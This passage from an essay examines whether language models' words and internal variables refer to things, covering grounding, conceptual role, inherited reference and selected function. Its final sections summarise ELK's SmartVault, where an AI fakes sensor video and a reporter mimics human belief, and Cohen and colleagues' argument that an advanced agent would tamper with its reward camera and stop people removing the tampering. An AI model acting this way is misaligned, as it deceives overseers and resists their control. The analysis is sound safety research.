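This reply works only if combined with Lewis's reply or something like it. If the relation can be reinterpreted along with the names, fixing what "red" and "yellow" refer to settles only those two words, and Putnam can still permute the referents of the other four.

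In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models a few fixed points, as labelled examples in a prompt, and tested whether they could label new cases. They used GPT-3, a text-trained model with 175 billion parameters, and four smaller GPT-2 models. For places, the prompt showed a few grids of 0s, each with a single 1, and named the 1's position. After examples of north, east and northeast, for instance, the model had to name positions such as south. For colours, the prompt paired numerical RGB codes with their names, including the main colours and many shades near one of them, and then asked about other codes.

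Patel and Pavlick compare this to getting lost in the woods. If someone points you north, you can work out where south is, but if they point east and call it north, you will take west for south. So they also tested rotated versions, in which every label moved by the same angle, and random versions, in which the labels had no order. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right for concepts missing from the prompt.

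| Concepts | True labels | Rotated or swapped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words, such as "left" | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

The GPT-2 models did little better than guessing. GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated labels as with true ones, which supports both the objection and the reply. The relations GPT-3 had learned from text fitted the rotated world about as well as the true one, and the examples determined which one it used.

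The scores need careful interpretation. If a prompt covers three of the eight compass directions, a model that guesses among the other five will be right 20% of the time, and three different guesses will include the right answer 60% of the time. GPT-3 got exactly 60% when Patel and Pavlick counted its three most likely answers. But guessing among the missing names should presumably have worked with random labels too, and GPT-3 got 9% with those. The scoring also accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". The paper's text gives a score of over 40% for colours, which its own table contradicts. The referents were also digits in a prompt, so the examples tied "north" to a place in a grid of characters, not to a physical direction.

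When the structure is noisy, two fixed points are not enough. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Aho and colleagues of how children learn words. Given two new words and two new pictures, the simulated learner chose the pairing that best fitted the similarities to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarly, when Gurnee and Tegmark held out countries, thousands of known places elsewhere fixed those countries' positions only roughly. Of the three replies, fixed points have the most direct experimental support, but they settle reference only gradually, and the structures must already match well.

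### Do all models learn the same structure?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, because the models would be converging on a single statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis were true, the structure the models share would be a good candidate for the natural structure that Lewis's reply requires.

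In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that two artefacts had inflated the evidence. The first comes from width. Several common measures give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and the score grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so wider models look more alike. The second comes from depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the best score will be higher for the deeper pair by chance alone.

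To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model many times, repeated the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still matched in which items are near which, but not in the distances, even between neighbours. Chance has much less effect on neighbour matches. If each of 1,001 items has ten neighbours, unrelated models share only 1% of them on average.

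On the structural view, neighbourhoods constrain reference less than distances do. Suppose four towns lie along a road at 0, 1, 3 and 4.5 kilometres. All six distances between them differ, so only one of the 24 ways to assign four names to the towns fits those distances. If we know only each town's nearest neighbour, the first two towns form one pair and the last two another, and eight assignments fit. With thousands of items and longer lists of neighbours, far fewer alternative assignments would fit, but models agree only partly on those lists.

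Later work supports the same conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that alignment weakened as the measure required closer agreement in similarity, and that the advantage of larger vision models faded. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better models are more alike only by the measure based on shared neighbours.

Ramidi and Scharp are more confident that a shared structure exists, but they reject the conclusion that it belongs to reality itself. It might come from the methods that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from the environments people live in. These explanations are hard to separate using models trained on human text and photographs, because people chose what to write about and what to photograph.

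### How a fixed point can form in training

A person with a list of examples is only one possible source of the fixed points a model needs. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how links between words and scenes arise from ordinary next-word prediction. They trained small language models from scratch on transcripts that included both conversations with children and notes about what was happening. Each noun had two separate tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. As with the coordinate bins in Section 6, nothing in the input indicated that "book" in a note and "book" in speech were related.

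The test measured how much a matching note helps the model predict the spoken word $v$. For 100 common nouns, Wu and colleagues compared contexts that contained the matching environment token with contexts that contained one of the other 99, using

$$G(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(v \text{ in speech} \mid v \text{ in the notes})}{P(v \text{ in speech} \mid \text{another noun in the notes})}\right].$$

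A $G$ of zero means the matching note doesn't help, and a $G$ of $\log 2$ means it typically doubles the word's probability. The models learned a positive $G$, and simple co-occurrence could not fully explain its size.

The link was concentrated in the middle layers. In one example, the notes mention a painted picture of a horse, and the child then says "my favorite animal is the". A single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, carried information from "horse" in the notes to the position where the model predicted the next word. Similar links arose in Mamba-2, a different architecture, but not in LSTMs, which compress all earlier text into a running state and can't look up an earlier token.

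Coelho Mollo and Millière objected that Harnad tied one inner item to another, and their objection applies to this experiment too. The note about the horse is text that a transcriber typed, so the model has linked two symbols. Wu and colleagues saw similar trends in a version that replaced the notes with photographs. A vision network trained without any text turned the photographs into vectors. In that version, the horse in front of the camera helps cause the token that the model links to the word.

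## An octopus on a telegraph cable: can text alone supply referents?

A model trained only on text has no photographs to connect it with horses. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a model can't learn what words mean, and they illustrated the argument with a story about an octopus.

In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is excellent at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways in the other's place. It manages small talk well. When she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with praise like her friend's. Then a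 bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks. Bender and Koller expected the imitation to fail here, because the octopus has never connected the signals for "bear" and "stick" with any objects.

They define the meaning of a language as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is what someone intends to communicate with it, such as a wish to have a window opened. The intention usually concerns things outside language, and the octopus receives only the first half of each pair. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

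1. A model trained on text receives only form, that is, strings of symbols and the patterns in how they follow each other.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not establish that relation.
4. So a model can't learn meaning from text alone.

The bear is no longer a good test, since current language models answer requests like the castaway's sensibly, perhaps because they have read far more than two people's messages. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. Their version drops the prediction that the octopus's replies will expose it, but the question about meaning remains. If the octopus sends a suitable message containing "coconut", is the message already about coconuts, or does it become so only when a castaway reads it?

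### Words learned by handling things

Harnad gave his own view of language models in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings. He considers a word directly grounded for someone who can recognise and manipulate the things it refers to. Most words don't need direct grounding, because a speaker can learn them from definitions that use words she already knows. But she can't learn every word this way, which was the point of his Chinese dictionary in Section 1.

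Suppose a four-word dictionary defines "foal" as a young horse, "horse" as an animal whose young is a foal, "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and "stripe" as a mark like those on a zebra. A reader who knows the other words in these definitions and has learned "horse" from real horses can work out "foal", but not "zebra" or "stripe", because each of those depends on the other. If she has also seen stripes, she can work out all four. Any two words are enough if one is "foal" or "horse" and the other is "zebra" or "stripe". Harnad and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words grounded in direct experience would be enough to define all the others in a real dictionary. People need not share the same 1,000, and they probably ground more than the minimum.

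Harnad was answering someone who had compared language models to blind people learning about colour from descriptions. He agreed that words can pass on such knowledge. But a blind person understands the descriptions because she has grounded enough of the words in touch, hearing and movement, whereas a language model has grounded none.

The objection from Section 1 was that Harnad's remedy ties one inner item to another. His 2023 wording partly avoids this, because he now requires a capacity to deal with apples, not just an inner picture of one. It is still hard to say what the capacity picks out as the referent, since a person who sorts apples well may also accept wax ones, which brings back the disjunction problem from Section 2.

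He also writes that a model's words mean nothing *to the model*. This claim is closer to Searle's argument, which was about understanding, than the original grounding problem was. Someone could accept that the octopus's words mean nothing to it and still think that its word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

### Meaning as a role among states

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some words need no link to the world. Someone who knows the word "and" can infer both "it is raining" and "it is cold" from "it is raining and cold", and can infer the combined sentence from the two separate ones. Arguably there is nothing more to know about the word, and a model could learn the whole pattern from text.

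Piantadosi and Hill extend this idea to meaning in general. They hold that the meaning of a state is its *conceptual role*, the way it relates to a system's other states, so they reject the second premise of the octopus argument. "Unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet, but a person can understand both without knowing this. Reference therefore seems neither necessary for meaning nor enough to explain it. Piantadosi and Hill also conclude that nobody can tell from a model's training data whether it has meanings, so training on text alone doesn't show that a model lacks them. One has to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

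A thought experiment that Putnam published in the 1970s shows that the theory leaves out reference. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" is a different chemical compound. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on the other planet would have had the same thoughts in the same relations, but each would have been talking about a different liquid, a difference that role can't explain. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they set out to explain meaning *without* reference. But an engineer who wants to know whether a unit tracks temperature is asking about reference, and the permutation argument in Section 7 suggests that roles alone won't supply it.

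Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore also objected that roles are too sensitive. If the meaning of a state depends on all its relations, every training step changes the meaning of every state, and states in two different models never have the same meaning. A defender can reply that only the important relations count, but must then specify which relations are important.

### Inheriting a referent

Richard Dedekind discovered the axioms of arithmetic before Giuseppe Peano, but many people have heard of Peano only as the man who discovered them. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that these people are still talking about Peano, and have a false belief about him. The name reached them through a chain of speakers going back to people who knew him. Putnam similarly admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some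 people could.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They object to the octopus argument's first premise, that the strings entering a model are bare shapes. People wrote those strings while using the words to refer to things. "Peano" in a training text is already part of a chain of uses that leads back to the mathematician, and when a model prints the name, it may add another link. If ants happened to trace "Peano" in the sand, no such chain would connect the shape to him.

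This theory explains how a model can be wrong. If a model claims that Peano was born in Dublin, the claim is false because it refers to Peano, who wasn't born there. The theory also applies to the octopus. Its signal for "coconut" comes from castaways who used it for coconuts, so the signal may refer to coconuts even though the octopus has never seen one. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* combines this theory with the role view. According to that paper, any reference in a model arises because people's use of words left relational traces in language, and training turned those traces into stable numerical relations.

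But Kripke held that a speaker joins the chain only if she intends to use the name for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to her pet aardvark, she starts a new chain. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* applies a similar requirement to language models. The same expression can refer to different things on different occasions, so the speaker's intentions have to determine which is meant, and the paper argues that language models have no such intentions.

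One possible reply is that something simpler than an intention can determine a word's referent. A model that has been discussing ranches and Dallas may be in a state that leads it to write about Paris, Texas, while another state leads it to write about Paris in France. The internal state then determines which city the sentence is about. Whether that counts as an intention is debatable, but anyone who gives this reply must accept that the word's referent depends partly on the model's internal variables as well as on the word's history.

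### Information and selection

A model manipulates vectors only according to their numerical values. Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose paper first circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal in February 2026, ask how those vectors can refer to things in the world, independently of how people interpret them. They call this the *vector grounding problem*. Harnad finds the change of name from "symbol grounding problem" unhelpful, since the numbers in a vector are symbols too. Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from theories of how brains represent things.

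The first is that the state carries information about the thing through some chain of causes. For a model trained on text, the chain runs through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language preserves a good deal of the world's structure. In "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, the order of the verbs is the order of the events. They also don't think an indirect chain is a special weakness of models. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to it.

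Information is easy to come by, as Section 1 showed with the map of Toronto, so the second condition is the more demanding one. Evolution or learning must have kept the state *because* it carried that information. Biologists and philosophers use the same idea to say what an organ is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is its function. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. Certain drawings make people see the edge of a triangle where there is none. A cell that responds to the missing edge is failing at its function, so its response is an error rather than a correct signal of "edge or trick drawing".

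Selection doesn't remove every such ambiguity. A frog's detector helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, but it also helped them catch small dark moving things, so both descriptions fit the history. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about finding the one correct description in a scientific theory. That may be reasonable for a biologist, but it is less satisfactory for someone who has to know whether a variable stands for temperature or daylight.

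### What fine-tuning selects

The clearest case for selection comes from *preference tuning*, in which developers train a finished text predictor further on people's judgements of its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank pairs of answers purely by factual accuracy. One common method, direct preference optimisation, reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

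Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model's probabilities for the answers are $\pi_0$ before tuning and $\pi$ now. The parameter $\beta$ sets how far tuning may move the model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and at first gives 40% to "Canberra" and 60% to "Sydney". With $\beta = 1$, the loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 80% and 20%, the first ratio is 2 and the second is one third, so the loss falls to $-\log(6/7)$, or 0.15. Across many questions, training preserves internal states that help the model pick the true answer. Their success depends on which city is the capital, and not just on which word usually comes next. On this argument, they have therefore acquired the function of carrying information about the world. They can have this function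 even if the model sometimes makes mistakes, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

The formula also shows a weakness in the argument. It includes two texts and a judge's choice between them, but nothing about Canberra itself. If the judge wrongly prefers "Sydney", the same calculation pushes the model toward that answer. Suppose judges are right about 95 questions in 100. A state that tracks the facts and a state that tracks the judges' beliefs do equally well on those 95, but only the state that tracks beliefs is rewarded on the other five. The history of selection therefore fits "what the judges believe" at least as well as "what is true", although training may not produce the state that tracks beliefs, which may be harder to learn.

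Some training doesn't use a judge. For instance, developers can reward a model when a program it wrote passes a set of tests, so the reward depends on what the program does when it runs. This is a better example of selection by the world, although it involves only a small part of the world.

The philosopher Grindrod has objected that preference tuning is too minor a step to give meaning to a model that lacked it, because models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states represent anything. Many simple animals have states that represent, and a complicated system may produce impressive output without any such states.

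### What text prediction selects

They are more cautious about *pre-training*, the earlier stage, when a model only learns to predict text. The argument is that there are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. For example, 1,000 cities make 499,500 pairs. If there are 1,000 ways to say which city in a pair is further north, a model could either memorise about 500 million sentences or store 1,000 latitudes and learn each phrasing once. Training should favour the more compact solution, and so select a state because it tracks latitude.

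Coelho Mollo and Millière offer the Othello network from Section 5 as their best example, and say that selection of this kind presumably happens only in limited domains. Open-ended text has few rules as strict as those of a board game. They also suggest that a few examples in a prompt can temporarily give a model a task about the world, and cite Patel and Pavlick's experiment pairing colour words with numerical codes. This seems their weakest case, since the codes were themselves text.

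The first condition distinguishes a model's map of real places from a map of Middle-earth learned from a novel. Marseille helped cause what people wrote about it, so the model's state can carry information about the city. Minas Tirith doesn't exist and had no such effect on the text, even though the model can use the same economical method to map it and the selection looks the same in both cases.

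Because function depends on history, two models can have the same weights but differ in what they represent. In a thought experiment called Swamp LLM, one model is trained normally, while a second is initialized, by an extraordinary chance, with the weights the first has after training. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the second model's states refer to nothing, although even brief further training would begin to change that. In a variant, the second model is pre-trained normally, and only the changes that fine-tuning would have made happen by chance. Its states then have the referents that pre-training gave them, but not any that fine-tuning would have added.

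The probes and interventions described in earlier sections give the same result on a trained model and on one that has the same weights by accident. If the function-based theory is correct, these tests can't establish reference without evidence about why training produced the variable.

### Borrowed contact with the world

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023) makes a broader version of the objection about judges. Theories of selected function became credible through their application to animals such as frogs. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so the animal that has the internal state also suffers from its errors. With a language model, people have the contact with the world, and the model is selected for producing text that satisfies them.

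Cojocariu adds a distinction between causal *ancestry* and causal *coupling*. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, because it stops responding when someone takes the fly away. Fires are only part of a language model's causal ancestry. People who had seen fires wrote about them, and that writing helped shape the model's weights, but putting out a fire changes nothing in the model. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "heavy" and "outside" soon adapts to the low gravity and deadly air, but the model keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air until it is trained on what the settlers write.

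Coupling is a real difference, and anyone relying on a model in a changing situation should care about it, but it is less clear that reference requires it. A settler who had slept through the voyage might wake up and make the same suggestion, and we would say that she was referring to the outside but was badly wrong about it. Historians refer to Carthage without being coupled to it. Cojocariu could answer that historians learned other words from direct encounters, which is Harnad's position.

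His other comparison works less well. He says that a photograph preserves the structure of a cat without referring to the cat, and that a language model is more like an AI-generated picture, which has had no contact with any cat. But cats are among the indirect causes of a picture generator trained on photographs, just as fires are among the indirect causes of a language model. The generator lacks a link to one *particular* cat, which is a narrower objection than having had no contact with any cat.

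In 2025, Luciano Floridi and colleagues used category theory to compare how people and language models get from content to statements that are true or false. They concluded that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because the models work on text that people have already connected to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept nearly all of this, but they would add that people, too, get most of their words from others who had already connected them to things. The remaining dispute is whether a speaker must make some of these connections herself. The octopus story doesn't settle that, because it describes a creature that makes none and relies on the reader's intuition about the case.

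### The word and the variable behind it

Part of the disagreement disappears once we ask separately what a model's words refer to and what its internal variables refer to. London is about six degrees of latitude further north than Montreal, but Montreal has much colder winters. Suppose a language model has a variable that is high for places with cold winters, and uses it to answer questions about north and south. Asked which of the two cities is further north, it writes "Montreal is north of London".

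If words inherit their reference, "north" in this sentence refers to north, and the sentence is false. The variable, however, tracks winter cold, and its value is correctly higher for Montreal than for London. The theory of inherited reference does not determine what the variable refers to, since nobody handed it down and no community uses it.

The function-based theory does apply to the variable, but what the variable represents depends on the training. If training kept the variable because it helped to predict words like "snow" and "coat", it represents cold. If developers then reward correct answers about north and south, and training keeps the variable because it usually leads to the right answer, it could acquire the function of tracking latitude. Its value for Montreal would then be an error, even if that value had never changed.

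Coelho Mollo and Millière derive the meaning of a model's output from the internal states that produce it, and they note that users could therefore misinterpret a model. Their theory seems to imply that, before the model is rewarded for accuracy, its "north" means something like "colder". The sentence about Montreal would then be true and an English reader would have misunderstood it, which is an odd way to treat an English sentence. For text that people read, the inherited meaning is the sensible standard, because readers rely on it. But it doesn't help a researcher decide which internal variable to trust, and a model that uses "north" correctly in most sentences may have no variable for latitude.

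A model can also have a variable but no word for it. The Othello network has a variable for "mine" and "yours", but its vocabulary contains only moves. In a 2026 summary of their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because the pressures that shaped them differ so much from those on people. If so, many variables may have no matching word in any human language, and a researcher's name for one will be an approximation.

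### Cameras, tools and robots

Adding a camera to a model that has only read about coconuts does less than one might expect to help it refer to them. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to give matching photographs and captions similar vectors, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave its states the function of tracking anything beyond the match itself. Other systems attach a vision network to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The language model keeps whatever referents it had, and the vision network adds a link between representations of words and pictures inside the system.

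Harnad thinks a camera could at most help a system recognise things, and he also requires the ability to manipulate them. Cojocariu thinks images in large parallel batches cannot replace one creature's series of encounters with things that matter to it. On the role view, pictures add states and relations, which can narrow down the possible assignments (Section 7). If reference is inherited, a system needs no camera for existing words, but one would help it take part in naming something nobody has described yet.

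Tools supply some of the coupling that a text-trained model lacks. If a model can query a weather station, the number in its input changes when the temperature does. Harnad would presumably call the number one more symbol, and it means degrees only because somebody calibrated the station. Under the function-based theory, it is hard to say which part of such a system does the representing. Coelho Mollo and Millière list the base model, a planning module and the whole loop of tool use as candidates, and suspect that different parts may acquire content in different ways.

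The sides come closest to agreeing about robots. Harnad writes that a language model which was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot" at grounding its words if it learned to recognise and handle enough things and could perform at or near human level. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a body is unnecessary because fine-tuning on text can be enough. They also think a body is not sufficient, because a language model that only turns requests into commands for a separate controller learns nothing from what the robot's arm does.

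But some newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, words, the positions of their own joints and the movements they make. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that training keeps some states in these systems because those states lead to actions that change the world in the intended way. Training still needs a way to judge whether an action has succeeded. If success is judged from camera images, training will favour whatever makes the picture look right, and a coconut that only looks as if it is in the basket will count as a success.

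## A diamond in a vault: the thing or what the camera shows

A robot trained on camera images can succeed by making the picture look right, and the same problem arises for a system that guards something valuable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, whose many sensors and actuators protect a diamond.

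The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. Its main part is a learned model that predicts the rest of a video from the first part and a possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating from this second model.

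People can follow the simple sequences but not the complicated ones. A complicated one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

To forecast what a camera will show after somebody has tampered with it, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore proposes training a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

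This reasoning is more convincing for the tampering than for the diamond. If a thief makes the camera replay an old recording, nothing that happens to the diamond afterwards can change the video. Computing where the diamond went then wouldn't improve the predictions of a model trained only on video. Even a perfect reporter might therefore be able to reveal the recording but not the theft, though revealing the recording would be enough to reject the plan.

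### Two reporters with the same training loss

The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people can judge. For example, a weak AI could run the vault, so that any tampering would be easy to spot. The hope is that the reporter would also answer correctly when a stronger AI does something that people can't follow.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each make inferences with a *Bayes net*. This is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, along with the probability of each variable given those that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each position in space. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

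The *direct translator* converts one set of variables into the other. It goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then sets the person's variable to match. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them. If $z$ stands for the predictor's internal variables, $v(z)$ for its predicted video and $a$ for the actions, the two reporters compute

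$$\text{translator: } t(z), \qquad \text{simulator: } s(v(z), a).$$

| Case | Diamond in the vault? | Camera shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | yes | a diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Theft in plain view | no | an empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| Crude drawing held over the lens | no | a crude drawing | no | no | no |
| Perfect fake, not in training | no | a diamond | – | no | yes |

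Both reporters get the three training cases right, so both have a loss of zero, and no number of similar cases would distinguish them. They differ only on the last row, which nobody can label correctly from the video. If the vault relies on a human simulator, its search will accept the plan with the fake, because the simulator outputs "yes".

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If a good fake fools the people who label the cases, only the simulator matches their label, so training favours it, as with the mistaken judges in Section 8. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because a tie already causes trouble. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the outcome of such a tie to a coin flip.

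### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which the reporter would give a clearly wrong answer even though the predictor has the information needed to answer correctly. The situation may be unlikely, as long as it is possible. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to propose something else.

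One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. If the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would then give the wrong answer, while the direct translator would give the right one.

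The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. It does as well as the translator on every trick a human operator can devise. But it would miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows, and a more capable vault AI might find such an attack.

The builder can then use AI assistants to teach people more science so that they understand more attacks. But the predictor is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, and this process may find useful patterns more easily than people can explain them scientifically. People could also try to adopt the best predictive model outright, but it may not have a variable for anything they would call a diamond (see Section 11).

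### Penalising the wrong reporter

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, something about how they compute might. One can choose the reporter $r$ that minimises

$$\text{loss}(r) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(r),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number. When two reporters have the same loss, the one with the smaller penalty wins. The task is then to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

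*Complexity* may favor a translator over a human simulator only when the predictor is small enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary, but that dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes a billion parameters, and the translator needs one parameter for every thousand variables in the predictor. The translator is then simpler for predictors with fewer than a trillion variables, and the simulator is simpler for larger ones. A predictor that works with atoms or fields might need a very long dictionary to work out how many people are in a room.

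The simulator may not need its own model of people. If the predictor has to forecast what a guard will do after looking at the screen, it may already have a variable for whether the guard thinks the diamond is safe. A reporter that read this variable would be both short and fast.

*Computation time* may also favour the translator. The predictor has already inferred what happened, and the translator can reuse the results, while the simulator has to run a separate inference through the human model. This helps only if the training cases are hard for the simulator and the translator can still solve them. An encrypted message, for instance, would be hard for the simulator, but the translator couldn't read it either. If the cases are easy, the simulator's computation time stays fixed while the translator's grows with the predictor, so the simulator eventually becomes faster. Christiano and colleagues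 found this counterexample less decisive than the others, and left open whether a clever choice of training cases could favour the translator.

*Dependence on later variables* is a more specific sign of a simulator. The predicted video comes at the end of the predictor's computation, but the diamond's location should appear earlier. One could therefore penalise a reporter for both its own computation and all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads.

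| Sequence of events | When the truth is settled | When a person's belief is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Theft behind a fake screen at minute 3, screen rips at minute 9 | minute 3 | minute 9 |
| Camera fixed to show a diamond at minute 2, theft at minute 5 if nobody can notice | minute 5 | minute 2 |

In the first row, the translator can answer six minutes earlier. In the second, it is clear by minute 2 that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the thief hasn't yet decided whether to take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that people will think so. The penalty favors this shortcut if it ever saves time in training without causing an error.

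A fourth proposal penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. Rearranging the predictor's internal variables would break the translator's dictionary, but a simulator would keep working as long as it could still find the video. However, a simulator could also work with only one predictor if it memorised what that predictor is supposed to look like and gave nonsense answers whenever it found anything different. Memorising the predictor is easy if it has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few physical laws would.

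Despite these counterexamples, each penalty rules out some bad reporters, and several together might rule out most of the likely ones. But the counterexamples show that "simple", "fast" and "early" are proxies for "direct translation", and a reporter can have these properties without translating directly.

### A number on a box

The reporter has no influence over which cases it sees. An agent that acts in the world can run its own experiments, but *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that this could make the problem worse.

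In one thought experiment, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it as a reward to an agent, which tries to maximize its reward. So far, the number on the box and the number the camera reads have always matched, so either could explain all the past rewards. The agent can test which explanation is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.3, the agent will get a reward of 0.3 if the reward depends on the box's number, and 1 if it depends on what the camera reads.

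The reward will be 1, because the signal comes from the camera. In the vault, the training data fit the intended and unintended explanations equally well, but here the result of the experiment supports the unintended one. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent may conclude that people cared about the reward signal and not about the state of the world, and that "no observation can refute that". This is also the problem Roche and Sober raised about chains of causes (Section 2), since the nearer cause matches the signal at least as well as the distant one.

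A rough calculation shows why the agent would bother to test this. Suppose that it gives the camera explanation a probability of 10%, that the test costs 0.01 in lost reward, and that it has 1,000 steps left. If the camera explanation is right, the paper is worth an extra 0.7 at each step. The expected gain is

$$0.1 \times 0.7 \times 1{,}000 = 70,$$

which is far more than the cost. An agent that learned this would then have a reason to stop anyone from removing the paper. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

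That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands what it could gain by learning more.
- It has no strong initial bias against the camera explanation.
- It can test the two explanations cheaply.
- Its possible actions are varied enough to include some way of taking control of the reward.
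- It would probably beat people who tried to stop it, if winning were possible.

The assumption about initial bias matters a great deal. If the agent gave the camera explanation a probability of one in a billion, the expected gain would be 0.0000007, and the test would not be worth running. Nobody has shown what initial probability a trained network would give that explanation, or whether networks assign such probabilities at all.

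Another objection is that a trained agent may not pursue reward. In many systems, the reward only changes the network's weights during training, and the finished network never receives any. It may keep whatever habits earned reward without having a variable for the reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet many people use contraception. Cohen discussed whether reward is the real target, and how far the evolution analogy goes, in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The objection is strong against applying the argument to any network trained with rewards, but much weaker against a system built to predict its future reward and search for plans that increase it.

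Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways to avoid the problem and raise concerns about each. One is to make the agent care only about the near future. In the example, that alone doesn't help, because even a single step gives an expected gain of 0.07, which is more than the agent loses by running the test. Limiting the agent's concern to the near future would help if tampering took longer than the period it cared about. Other options include imitating people instead of maximising reward, and inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

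The SmartVault avoids part of the problem. It rates predicted videos with a model it learned beforehand, so planning to tamper with a future reward signal doesn't improve a plan's rating. Planning to fake the video still does, because the rating depends on what the video shows.

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

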